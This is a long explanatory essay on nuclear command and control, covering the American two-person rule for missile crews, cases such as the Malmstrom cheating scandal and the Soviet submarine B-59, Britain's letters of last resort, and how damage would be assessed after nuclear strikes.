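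The respondents only had to accept a description of an automated system. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, and the enemy might suspect a hidden switch. The Soviet Union did neither, because it kept Perimeter secret from the people it was supposed to deter. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that such a threat would be extremely dangerous. It would be believable because no one could stop the system from launching, even after a false warning.

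## Carrying out the order under the two-person concept

A president's order to use nuclear weapons has no effect until missile, submarine or bomber crews act on it. The crews have to confirm that the order is genuine, but they are not asked to judge whether it is right. Their rules make it very hard for anyone to fire a weapon alone.

### From the message to the launch

Two officers run each launch center for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate an order by comparing codes before preparing or firing a missile. If the order is valid, they unlock the missiles with a code from outside the launch center and turn their keys together. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

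Even then, the missiles do not fire promptly unless a crew in another launch center gives the same command. If only one crew gives it, a delay allows the other crews to notice the command and block it. At least two launch centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately try to stop it. These rules also apply in wartime. Commanders can waive some of them in an emergency, but nobody may fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

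A bomber crew also needs a code from outside before it can use its weapons, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook. Bombers can turn back, which gives commanders more time to correct a mistake.

### What the second person is there to check

The two-person concept applies to maintenance, transport and guard duty as well as launching. It is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" (U.S. Air Force, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, 2013). Each team member must know the task well enough to spot a mistake promptly and must act at once to stop it. But the rules allow one fully certified pilot to fly a single-seat aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, so the concept can't protect against everything that might happen in the air.

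In a launch center, the second officer checks that the message is valid and that the first officer follows the procedure, but neither officer checks whether the war is justified. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for preventing unauthorized access, inadvertent launches, deliberate launches without proper orders, and nuclear explosions in accidents. A disastrous order from the president would violate none of them, because the document names the president as the sole authority for nuclear use.

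Codes held outside the crew also support the two-person concept. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters such a code. Not every American weapon has every type of lock, but crews of long-range missiles and bombers all depend on a code from outside, so two officers who agreed to fire without an order would still lack the code they need.

The other safeguard is personnel screening. Before people can work with nuclear weapons, officials investigate their backgrounds, review their medical and service records, check their qualifications and interview them. Officials then re-evaluate them periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

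The Pentagon defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance, so it does not claim that these measures are perfect. Bruce Blair claimed that he worked out how to launch missiles without authorization while he was a missile officer, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Outsiders can't easily verify that claim, and the equipment has changed since he served.

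### When both people make the same mistake

If each officer would wrongly comply with 1 percent of bad orders, both would comply with just one in 10,000 only if their mistakes were independent. They may not be independent, because the officers have the same commander, receive the same message and have had much the same training. Minuteman crews spend two to three months practising in simulators at Vandenberg, a base in California, and then train for another month or two at their own base, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016).

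The table shows what happens if some of each officer's mistakes come from a cause that affects everyone. The 1 percent and the shares in the first column are invented.

| Share of mistakes with a common cause | Both officers in one crew comply | All four officers in two crews comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
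| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If only one mistake in 100 has a common cause, the risk for a single crew almost doubles. If one in ten does, adding a second crew hardly helps. The same problem limits the value of two warning sensors.

Which row applies depends on the kind of mistake. Two officers probably misread characters in a code independently of each other, so the second check is very valuable against that mistake. It is also valuable against an officer who wants to fire without an order, since the other officer has no reason to go along. But if someone sends an order by mistake with a valid code, both officers will find that the code matches, however careful they are, so the second check adds almost nothing.

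Modern safety requirements for American nuclear weapons specify two safety switches that respond to different signals, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. Missile crew officers are less independent of each other than these switches, because they all train to respond to a valid order in the same way.

### Why adding people can backfire

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examines why adding guards might make nuclear facilities less secure. Extra guards don't help if one cause can defeat them all. Each guard may also make less effort because others are on duty, and managers may take more risks because they feel safer.

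In one lapse that fits this argument, three missile crew officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in July 2008 while supposed to be guarding launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the codes were out of date, so the lapse did not compromise security. Each officer may have relied on the other two, or the same long shift may have exhausted all three.

In 2013, crews at two bases left the blast door of their launch center open while one officer slept. The rules allow one officer to nap only if the door is closed. The Air Force punished both the commander and the deputy each time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The officers may have felt safe because other security measures protected the site, which would be an example of Sagan's third problem.

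Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three explanations, including the common cause. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that planners should think carefully about how many guards to use, not that extra guards are useless. The table supports Bunn, since a second officer halves the risk even when half of all mistakes have a common cause.

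### The cheating at Malmstrom

The best evidence that missile officers can fail together comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In 2013, investigators looking into alleged drug activity found material from job proficiency exams on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*).

The Air Force eventually implicated 100 officers and found the allegations against nine unsubstantiated, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. That leaves 91 of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, while others had known and not reported it. If the base had paired its officers at random, nearly a quarter of its crews would have had both members involved.

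Four officers, known as the librarians, were at the core of the cheating, according to PBS's *Four librarians core nuclear cheating ring*. But the investigation found that leaders pressured young officers to score highly "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short, the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reported. Three official reviews largely reached the same conclusions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

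In the cheating scandal, one cause, pressure from commanders, led dozens of screened and certified officers into the same misconduct. Many of them also kept quiet about their colleagues, although the two-person concept depends on people acting when they see something wrong. The Air Force discovered the cheating through an unrelated investigation. Cheating on an exam is very different from firing a missile, however, so we can't infer from the scandal which row of the table applies to a launch.

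### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering had flown rescue missions in Vietnam before he began training as a missile officer during Nixon's presidency. In class, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course. It said he had no "need to know" the answer, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. He left the service after two years of appeals.

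Hering told the board that he was not trying to avoid lawful orders. His oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful ones, so he thought he needed a way to tell whether an order was lawful. He said in an interview that he had a need to know "because I am a human being".

He had found a gap, since the codes verify that the order is authentic but not that the president's judgment is sound. Decades later, Blair told Slate that nobody had yet answered the question. The Air Force also had a practical reason not to invite officers to judge each order. A crew underground would have to do so within minutes and without seeing the warning data.

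Hering's doubts were probably not unusual. A lieutenant colonel testified in the case of another officer, whom the Air Force discharged in 1981, that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training (U.S. Claims Court, 1989). If trainees learn that voicing such concerns can end a career, those who remain will either have settled their doubts or learned to hide them. That makes crews more reliable at carrying out orders and less likely to question a wrong one.

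### The disputed Okinawa order of 1962

John Bordne, a former missile mechanic, claims that on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, crews on Okinawa received a coded order to launch their nuclear missiles. In his account, the captain of his crew became suspicious because only one of their four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union. A lieutenant at another site was going ahead with the launch, so the captain sent two armed men to stop him. The captain then asked for the order to be confirmed or withdrawn, and a major withdrew it.

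Six other airmen who served at the missile sites say in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* that the near launch never happened. One said that a mechanic could not have known the targets. Another, who helped check the crews' performance, said that his team would have had to investigate such an incident. Air Force historians found no record of it, and the captain has died.

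The Asia-Pacific Journal's *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, a version of the Japanese news report that first publicized the claim, cited an anonymous second veteran as confirmation. Stars and Stripes identified and interviewed the man. He said he had been in the power room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

Sagan told the newspaper that missing records would not be strong evidence against the story, because officials sometimes cover up embarrassing events. That is fair, but the story still depends on one witness whom several colleagues contradict, which is too weak to establish that a crew's judgment prevented a nuclear attack. Even if true, the story would support both sides of the argument about crews, since one officer refused to launch and another was ready to.

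### Should a crew be free to refuse?

People who want crews to use their own judgment see them as the last moral barrier before mass killing. They point out that the Nuremberg trials rejected "following orders" as a defense for atrocities. Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article, goes further and urges crews never to turn their keys. He agrees with the Israeli military ethicist Moshe Halbertal, who told him that even nuclear retaliation is morally unacceptable.

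The argument against giving crews discretion is that an enemy who expected them to debate their orders might be less afraid to attack. Discretion would also shift part of the decision from an elected president to junior officers who know far less about the situation. They might refuse a justified order, such as one to strike missiles that an enemy was about to fire.

Both sides may overestimate what a single refusal could do. Two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles, so stopping a launch would require at least four crews to refuse, and one of them would have to block the fifth crew's command if it went ahead. If one officer in ten would refuse, and either officer's refusal would stop a two-person crew, about 19 percent of crews would refuse. If the crews decided independently, four or more of the five would refuse only about 0.6 percent of the time.

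Refusals could be much more effective if crews shared a reason for doubt. If all five crews always made the same choice, the chance of stopping the launch would rise to 19 percent. As with senior commanders, an order given outside a crisis would be more likely to cause such doubt than one prompted by a false warning. Crews are therefore a weak barrier against the errors most likely to arise under pressure.

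Senior commanders are better placed to object, because they can speak to the president and consult lawyers. A government could also answer Hering without asking crews to judge the law, by requiring a second official to certify that an order was lawful and send a separate code with it. Crews would still only compare codes, but a match would also show that the official had certified the order as lawful. But the second official could block or delay a justified order, which matters most when missiles are already on their way.

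### Automating the message

Software could receive an order, compare the codes and show the crew whether the order was valid. This would remove little judgment, because comparing codes is already a checklist step. It might save time and catch the mistakes that tired people make. If it cut two minutes from the crews' work, planners could in principle give the president two more minutes to decide.

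The danger of automation is that every crew would depend on the same program. Suppose a pair of officers accepts one invalid message in 10,000. A program that accepted one in a million would be 100 times better than the pair. But if two crews erred independently, both would accept only one invalid message in 100 million, which is 100 times better than the program. If one in ten of the officers' mistakes had a common cause, as in the table, the program would be much safer than two crews. Officials can't know whether automation would reduce the risk without studying how often crews make the same mistakes.

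An attacker would also have more to gain from corrupting a program that every launch center used. Pentagon policy requires the military to certify software before using it in nuclear operations, and one of the four surety standards covers unauthorized actions by digital means. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) implements the Air Force's rules on safe design and certification. There appears to be no public evidence that the Air Force uses AI to handle launch orders.

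The officers could limit the danger by comparing the codes by hand while the software checked them separately, and stopping if the two results differed. This check would be independent only if the officers finished their comparison before they saw the software's result. Otherwise they might rely on that result and turn their keys.

Automating the launch itself would be a much larger change, and it would go against Congress's 2024 policy, which favors positive human actions at this step. The Pentagon's handbook also says that a person must enter the signal that shows human intent, because the weapon cannot store it. A fully automatic system would remove the small chance that a crew would refuse, and the chance that someone would notice a practice order in the wrong format and call to check.

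## Submarine commanders and Britain's letters of last resort

A missile submarine on patrol stays hidden by staying silent, so its commander can receive an order but normally can't ask about it, whereas a missile crew in an underground launch center can call someone if a message looks wrong. The commander may also still be at sea, with working missiles, after everyone entitled to give an order has died. Britain prepares for that by keeping a letter from the prime minister in a safe on each of its four missile submarines.

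### Why British submarines have no lock

In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019) explains that a missile submarine would transmit only if it could no longer do its main job, because a signal might reveal its position, so the Royal Navy can't accept any control that requires a submarine to reply. Gower commanded two submarines and was later the defense ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command. For decades, crews had to be able to receive messages at all times. Their missiles are now at several days' notice to fire and have had no targets loaded since 1994, and crews practice continuous reception for only part of each patrol.

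A permissive action link, a lock that opens only with a code, would stop a crew from firing without orders. But if an attack killed everyone ashore who held the code, the submarine could never fire. Gower says Britain fits no such locks because of its last-resort policy, and deduces that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies.

American submarines reportedly gained a coded control in the 1990s, but the date and design are unconfirmed. Smith, a writer summarizing a BBC *Newsnight* investigation, reports only that the United States and France introduced release codes, while British submarine commanders can launch without the prime minister's authorization. They are not permitted to do so, but no code prevents them. In 1966 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, raised the need for safeguards on British weapons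 with Defence Secretary Denis Healey.

Geography may explain part of the difference. The United States has widely spread command posts, some of them in aircraft, so it can more reasonably expect that someone able to send a code would survive. Britain is small, and its leaders and military headquarters are close together.

### From the prime minister to the submarine

A small group of ministers and officials advises the prime minister on whether to launch. The armed forces have a formal say only on whether an option is feasible.

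Officials draft a short message that identifies the chosen targets and the launch time. The prime minister authenticates it at a secure site, probably the bunker under the defense ministry in London. Two authorized operators handle the message at every stage. Transmitters send it by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it. The crew then moves the submarine to a safe firing position and waits for the ordered time.

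The prime minister can't count on a second message arriving in time to cancel a launch order. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister who had any doubt to hold the order back until the last safe moment. An American president, by contrast, is under pressure to decide quickly because of the missiles in silos.

Crews practice with dummy messages, which use separate encryption so nobody can mistake them for real orders. Gower says no test firing message has ever failed to arrive. But he accepts that nobody can test the system under the conditions that would matter most, after a nuclear attack on Britain.

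### Who takes over from the prime minister

In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies who may order a launch if the prime minister dies. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post about British nuclear command, quotes a declassified brief from June 1983 that shows how this worked at the time. Officials wrote the brief in case the general election produced a new prime minister.

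One deputy would stay in central London, and the other would go to the naval headquarters at Northwood, on the city's outskirts. Small groups of ministers and officials could scatter around the country. If London was destroyed and both deputies were dead, the senior surviving minister would take control of the submarines, which carried Polaris missiles at the time.

Only the Air Force commander had predelegated authority to retaliate. He could use it if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he couldn't get a political decision, because bombers that had taken off to escape an attack would soon run out of fuel. The brief gave the fleet's commander no such authority, since the submarines could survive an attack and wait.

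### What is in the safe

The letters apply if all these people are dead or out of contact. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian news report, describes senior officers visiting a new prime minister with draft letters. The prime minister can use a draft or write from scratch, and the room has a shredder for discarded pages. The four finished letters are identical. Each goes into a safe inside another safe, and officials destroy it unopened when a new prime minister's letter replaces it.

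Accounts differ on when the practice began. Gower dates the last-resort arrangements to Britain's first missile submarines in the late 1960s. Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a Polaris submarine who left the Navy in 1981, wrote in reply to Gower that the letters came later. The 1983 brief mentions Margaret Thatcher's instructions, so they existed by then.

The same brief states that Thatcher's instructions would "cease to be operative" under a new prime minister, but more recent press reports say old letters remain valid until new ones reach the submarines. Under the rule in the brief, a submarine at sea when the government changed might have had no valid letter for weeks.

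Il Post reported in July 2026 that writing the letters would be one of Andy Burnham's first tasks as prime minister. There appears to be no public confirmation that he has written them. If he hasn't, and if the more recent reports are right, the submarines carry letters written by his predecessor, Keir Starmer.

The wording of the letters is secret, but writers have long listed four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or join an allied command. Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, copied a version from a 2002 review of books, including one by the historian Peter Hennessy. In that version, the commander might sail to Australia or put the submarine under American command, provided that country was "still there".

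No official document confirms the list of options. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, asked the defense ministry for documents showing whether it was accurate. The ministry replied in July 2026 that it held none and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. Historians will probably never be able to check, because the ministry confirmed in 2015 that nobody keeps a letter after a new one replaces it.

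### How a commander would conclude that the state is gone

Under the 1983 brief, the submarine's commander would open a first envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. That envelope held the fleet commander's instructions on when to open a second, which contained the prime minister's letter. Four hours of silence was therefore not enough by itself to justify a launch. The current rules are secret, but Gower writes that the process is long and has many steps.

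The most famous check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting *Today*, its morning news program. Arms Control Wonk (2007) described several days without the program as one of the last tests. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* lists this check after attempts to hear from various levels of naval and defense command, but calls the length of the wait a rumor.

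Forsyth provides better evidence. He wrote that listening to the BBC was an intrinsic part of checking whether Britain was under attack, and cited *The Silent Deep*, a history of the submarine service by Hennessy and James Jinks. His account makes it likely that Polaris officers used the BBC this way, but it doesn't show that the program's silence was ever a formal condition for opening the letter, or that it is one today.

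Silence is weak evidence that the British state has been destroyed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault cuts off all naval broadcasts to a submarine for four hours once every ten years, and an attack destroys the state once every 10,000 years. After four hours of silence, the chance that the state was gone would be only about 1 in 1,000. If faults that last several days are 100 times rarer, the chance after several days of silence would still be only 1 in 11. The chance would be much higher if the silence began during a war.

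The BBC test would add little if the fault was on board, since a broken receiver could cut off both the Navy and the BBC. Hearing a foreign station would be more useful because it would show that the equipment worked, and the station might report what had happened to Britain.

The commander can afford to be careful, because a hidden submarine loses little by waiting several days.

### Two judgments made at different times

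A letter of last resort divides the decision to retaliate between the prime minister and the submarine commander. The prime minister judges whether to retaliate, perhaps years before any attack and without knowing who will attack, why, or how many people will survive. If an attack comes, the commander judges what has happened. How much each of them decides depends on which of the reported options the prime minister chooses.

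| Reported instruction | Who decides whether to retaliate | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | The prime minister, in advance | Whether the state is gone, and who destroyed it |
| Don't retaliate | The prime minister, in advance | Whether the state is gone, and where to take the submarine |
| Use your own judgment | The commander | Everything |
| Join an allied command | The ally | Whether the state is gone, and whether the ally can still give orders |

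Even the first option leaves much to the commander's judgment. The commander can't tell from silence who attacked, and a letter that named an enemy in advance might name the wrong one. The American instructions that Lyndon Johnson changed in 1968 had the same defect, because they named China as a target no matter who had attacked.

Public statements give little indication of what a prime minister would write. In December 2008 a BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*, broadcast two opposite views. The American Prospect (2008) reports that Healey, who was never prime minister and had long since retired, would not have ordered retaliation even after a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. He had kept this secret during exercises to keep his job. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, had said in an older interview that he would have retaliated. Neither man revealed the contents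 of a letter.

Healey's statement is more surprising because he had been in charge of the forces whose threat depended on people believing the opposite. But the Soviets couldn't have known his view at the time. Gower likewise writes of the letters that an enemy can't rule out retaliation "whatever the PM has written". A prime minister can therefore secretly order the commander not to fire without weakening deterrence. This only works if past letters stay secret too, which is a good reason to destroy them.

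### Whether the captain may hold back

Forsyth and Gower also disagreed about what a captain should do with a genuine order. Forsyth wrote that he and his captain had agreed to fire only if they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If an order arrived while the BBC was broadcasting normally, they would have paused and might have broken radio silence to call home. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gaping hole in British and NATO security.

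Unlike a silo crew, a submarine crew with a radio and some time has at least one independent check on whether an order makes sense. If someone sent a valid order by mistake in peacetime, officers who thought like Forsyth might prevent a catastrophe. But they might also disobey a deliberate order to use nuclear weapons first. Forsyth intended to disobey such an order, although the decision on first use is the prime minister's to make.

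Gower then argued that captains aren't responsible under the Nuremberg Principles, the rules on war crimes drawn from the trials of Nazi leaders, because they don't know the targets. Forsyth replied that the principles contain no such exemption, and that a captain must turn a key before the missiles can fire. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM* (2019) likewise gives the captain final responsibility for deciding whether a launch is lawful.

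Gower's position is weaker for a letter than for a live order. A live order identifies the targets in a form the captain can't interpret, but with only a letter, someone on board may have to choose them.

Gower also relies on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which did not rule out nuclear use in extreme self-defense, when a state's survival is at stake. A captain who opens the letter has concluded that the state has not survived. A lawyer could answer that surviving civilians and allies still need defending, but that is harder to argue if the attack is over.

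### The Soviet submarine B-59

The best-known case of a submarine commander having to guess whether a war had started is that of the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel submarines that sailed for Cuba on October 1, 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, American warships surrounded B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedo.

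In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the head of the submarine's radio intercept group describes temperatures on board of 45 to 50°C, nearly dead batteries and men fainting from bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow, and shouted that war might already have started. What happened next is disputed, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, was on board and usually gets the credit for preventing a launch.

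| Account | Where he was | What happened | What prevented a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On board, below deck | While still submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Arkhipov, 1997 talk | Beside Savitsky on the conning tower | After they surfaced, American planes fired near the submarine and blinded Savitsky with searchlights; he could have dived and assumed that war had begun | They realized within a couple of minutes that the planes were firing past them |
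| Ryurik Ketov, 2012 interview | Commanding another submarine | After surfacing, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo | A signaling officer blocked the stairs, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back |

The National Security Archive published Arkhipov's talk in English in 2022. He was the only one of the three to see what happened on the tower, but he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not mention his own part. He was angry that a journalist had made the story public, so he had a motive to play it down. Ketov, who was not there, gave Arkhipov the largest role. Ketov said Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but Orlov said Savitsky summoned that officer and gave the order in person.

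The accounts of two more B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, don't settle the matter, partly because writers summarize them differently. The National Security Archive cites them as confirming that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. Peace News reports that they agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind. Ross, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, uses their accounts to argue that B-59 surfaced because its batteries were low, not because Arkhipov had talked Savitsky into it. Both versions could be partly true, since Savitsky may have lost his temper underwater and panicked again on the surface.

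The popular story that three officers voted and Arkhipov cast the deciding "no" goes beyond this evidence. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire. Orlov describes only a consultation, and according to the National Security Archive's commentary, a captain was authorized to use his weapons once war had begun. All the accounts come from decades later, but there is reasonably good evidence that Savitsky at least ordered the torpedo made ready. It is unknown how close he came to firing it.

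Savitsky misjudged whether war had begun, a question a British commander would also have to answer. He had no contact with his superiors, and he took that silence and the explosions around him as signs of war. But American ships were hunting him, his crew was collapsing, and he had little time, whereas a missile submarine in the deep Atlantic is much better placed to wait. In either situation, it is valuable to have another senior officer aboard who can question the captain's reading of events. Arkhipov, the group's chief of staff, was on B-59 only because he had to travel on one of the four submarines.

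### Whether the discretion is worth the risk

The main argument for leaving the decision on board the submarine is that it removes an enemy's incentive to kill the government. It also lets a leader threaten retaliation without relying on launch on warning or a semi-automatic system like Perimeter. Sharing the decision with a commander also helps because the commander can learn things the prime minister could not have known, such as whether the attack was an accident.

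Critics can answer that Britain accepts a permanent risk to cover a case that will almost certainly never happen. The blog Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter far less than people assume. The Soviets would have needed the greatest covert operation in history to kill every minister and deputy without warning, and British intelligence already thought a surprise attack unlikely in the 1960s. The blog still defends the letters, because an enemy who knew of a gap in the arrangements might try to exploit it. That is a fair reason to have instructions on board, but it does not show that operating without the lock is safe.

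Britain has kept a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969 without an unauthorized launch, but 57 years without one can't rule out an annual risk as high as 5 percent. The true risk is probably far lower, because a launch takes several people and the Navy chooses them carefully, but this protection depends on the crew rather than a physical barrier.

There is also a moral objection to ordering retaliation. By the time anyone opens the letter, deterrence has failed, and retaliation would kill huge numbers of people without saving anyone in the destroyed state. It could still be justified if it stopped further attacks on survivors or allies, but a prime minister writing in peacetime can't know whether it would.

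A prime minister could reduce these problems without a lock by writing conditions into the letter. For example, the letter could require the commander to identify the attacker from more than one source, conclude that the attack was deliberate, and get the second-in-command's agreement before firing. These conditions might prevent some justified retaliation, but an enemy would not know about them.

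## Judging damage and deciding on further strikes

After the first nuclear explosions, someone has to work out what the weapons hit, who fired them, and which forces and leaders each side still has. The leader, or whoever has taken over, must then judge whether the enemy is deliberately holding back, and decide whether to strike again, wait or try to end the war.

*Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) lists five nuclear decisions that a leader might face as a regional war escalates. Three come after a nuclear weapon has been used: how to answer a limited attack, whether to widen the strikes, and whether to go to all-out war.

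### How anyone would know what had happened

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a flash of light with two peaks, and the shape of the flash depends on the weapon's power. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, described light, X-ray and electromagnetic sensors that the United States was about to put on its navigation satellites. By comparing when the flash reaches several satellites, computers can locate the explosion to within a fraction of a kilometer. This requires very accurate clocks, which navigation satellites already carry, because light travels 300 meters in a millionth of a second.

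The flash of a nuclear explosion shows when and where it happened and roughly how large it was. It doesn't show who fired the weapon, whether the people in a bunker survived, or whether a mobile missile launcher had already driven away. To find that out, officers need missile tracks, photographs and reports from the units. Carter thought the most important use of the warning sensors might be to record the incoming attack, because a president might never get another clear indication of its scale.

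Under STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, the commands that assess missile attacks also assess explosions, and STRATCOM itself assesses those in space. According to Hayes, officers must assess each explosion separately, even after confirming others. This rule is sensible because a later explosion could be an accident or the work of a different country.

The explosions also disrupt the communications used to report them. High-frequency radio normally reaches beyond the horizon by bending back from the upper atmosphere, but nuclear explosions fill the layer below with electrons that absorb the signal. Satellite links at higher frequencies lose less signal because absorption falls with the square of the frequency, so at ten times the frequency it is a hundredth as strong. A single explosion several hundred kilometers up could send an electromagnetic pulse across the whole United States and cause harmful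 surges in electronic equipment. Carter wrote that complex systems can fail in so many ways that nobody can easily predict the result.

STRATCOM distinguishes "survivable" warning equipment, which should work almost normally until an enemy destroys it, from "endurable" equipment, which should keep working throughout a war, even as conditions get worse. Hayes expects reports from the endurable equipment to be slower, less frequent and of lower quality. If the data lines or the main computers fail, crews at the sensor sites read their data aloud over voice circuits.

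Airborne command posts are hard to hit in flight, but dust, radioactive clouds and electromagnetic pulses could disable them, and they eventually have to land. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball estimated that they could operate for at most about three days, because crews tire, engines run short of oil and the airfields would probably be destroyed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*.

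### A few weapons, or an attack on the command system

If an enemy used one or two nuclear weapons in a regional war, the president would still have advisers, satellites and working telephones, and could probably take hours or days to respond. An attack on the American command system would be very different. An online summary of Ball's 1981 study *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (Lin 1983, *long... paper on controlling nuclear war*) gives the estimate that 2 percent of Soviet warheads could have left the United States unable to carry out a coordinated and measured response. The forces could still have received an order for all-out retaliation, which requires much less information. A few explosions would not have caused the whole system to collapse.

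A limited strike is harder to manage for a country with a smaller command system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centers, which raises concerns that one strike could disable them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) warns that a country with a vulnerable arsenal may try to protect it in ways that lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. A strike the attacker considers limited could therefore cut off the other side's leader from most of his forces, or convince him that he is about to be cut off.

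### An example of conflicting reports

Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes at an American ally's port during a regional war. All the details here are invented.

| Minutes after the explosion | Report | Reassuring explanation | Alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Satellites record one nuclear explosion | The enemy fired a single warning shot | A larger attack has begun |
| 5 | No sensor tracked a missile to the port | A weapon on a ship exploded by accident | The enemy used a cruise missile that the sensors missed |
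| 12 | A nearby air base stops answering | The explosion disrupted its radios | A second weapon destroyed it |
| 30 | The enemy's leader promises no more strikes | He wants to stop | He is playing for time |
| 45 | Enemy missile launchers leave their shelters | They are dispersing to survive | They are preparing to fire |

Before the air base went silent, an officer put the chance that a second weapon had hit it at 20 percent. A destroyed base would certainly be silent, but an undamaged one could be too, because the first explosion could have knocked out its radios. If the chance of that is 50 percent, the silence should raise the officer's estimate only to 33 percent. An officer who forgets about the radio disruption and assumes that undamaged bases go silent just 2 percent of the time would raise the estimate to 93 percent.

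If the satellites would detect 95 percent of explosions and recorded none at the base, the chance that the base was hit falls from 33 to about 2 percent. But if war damage has left the satellite system able to detect only half of explosions, the chance falls only to 20 percent, the officer's starting estimate. An assessor therefore needs to know how well the sensors are working as well as what they have recorded.

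Suppose the base was undamaged and the enemy wanted to stop, but the president believes the alarming explanations and attacks the launchers. The enemy's leader, who had been trying to save those missiles, now has a strong reason to fire the rest. If the port explosion was an accident, the president has also started a nuclear war with a country that had not used a nuclear weapon. But if the base was destroyed and the president waits, the enemy may hit other bases before they can disperse their aircraft.

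### Whether a nuclear war could stay limited

Ball argued that a nuclear war probably couldn't be kept limited once the United States and the Soviet Union were striking each other's territory. Limiting it would require both sides to hit chosen targets, learn the results and adjust. In Ball's view, the radars, antennas and ground stations needed for this were large, fixed and easy to destroy, and strengthening them would not change that. Leaders who expected to lose them would feel pressure to launch large strikes while they still could. Ball also saw no sign in Soviet military doctrine of interest in limiting such a war. He discussed nuclear war confined to one region separately, in *Controlling Theatre Nuclear War* (1989).

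Carter illustrated the problem with a chain of eight steps in which the Soviet Union makes a limited attack, the United States understands it and answers in proportion, and the Soviet Union understands the answer and stops. If each step has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the war ends as intended only 43 percent of the time. Two such exchanges in a row would both go as intended about 19 percent of the time.

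Carter chose the 10 percent arbitrarily, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the plan would work 92 percent of the time. Not every error would lead to all-out war either, because fewer weapons might be fired if an order never arrived. Still, the example shows that a limited war needs many things to go right on both sides, and the American government controls only some of them.

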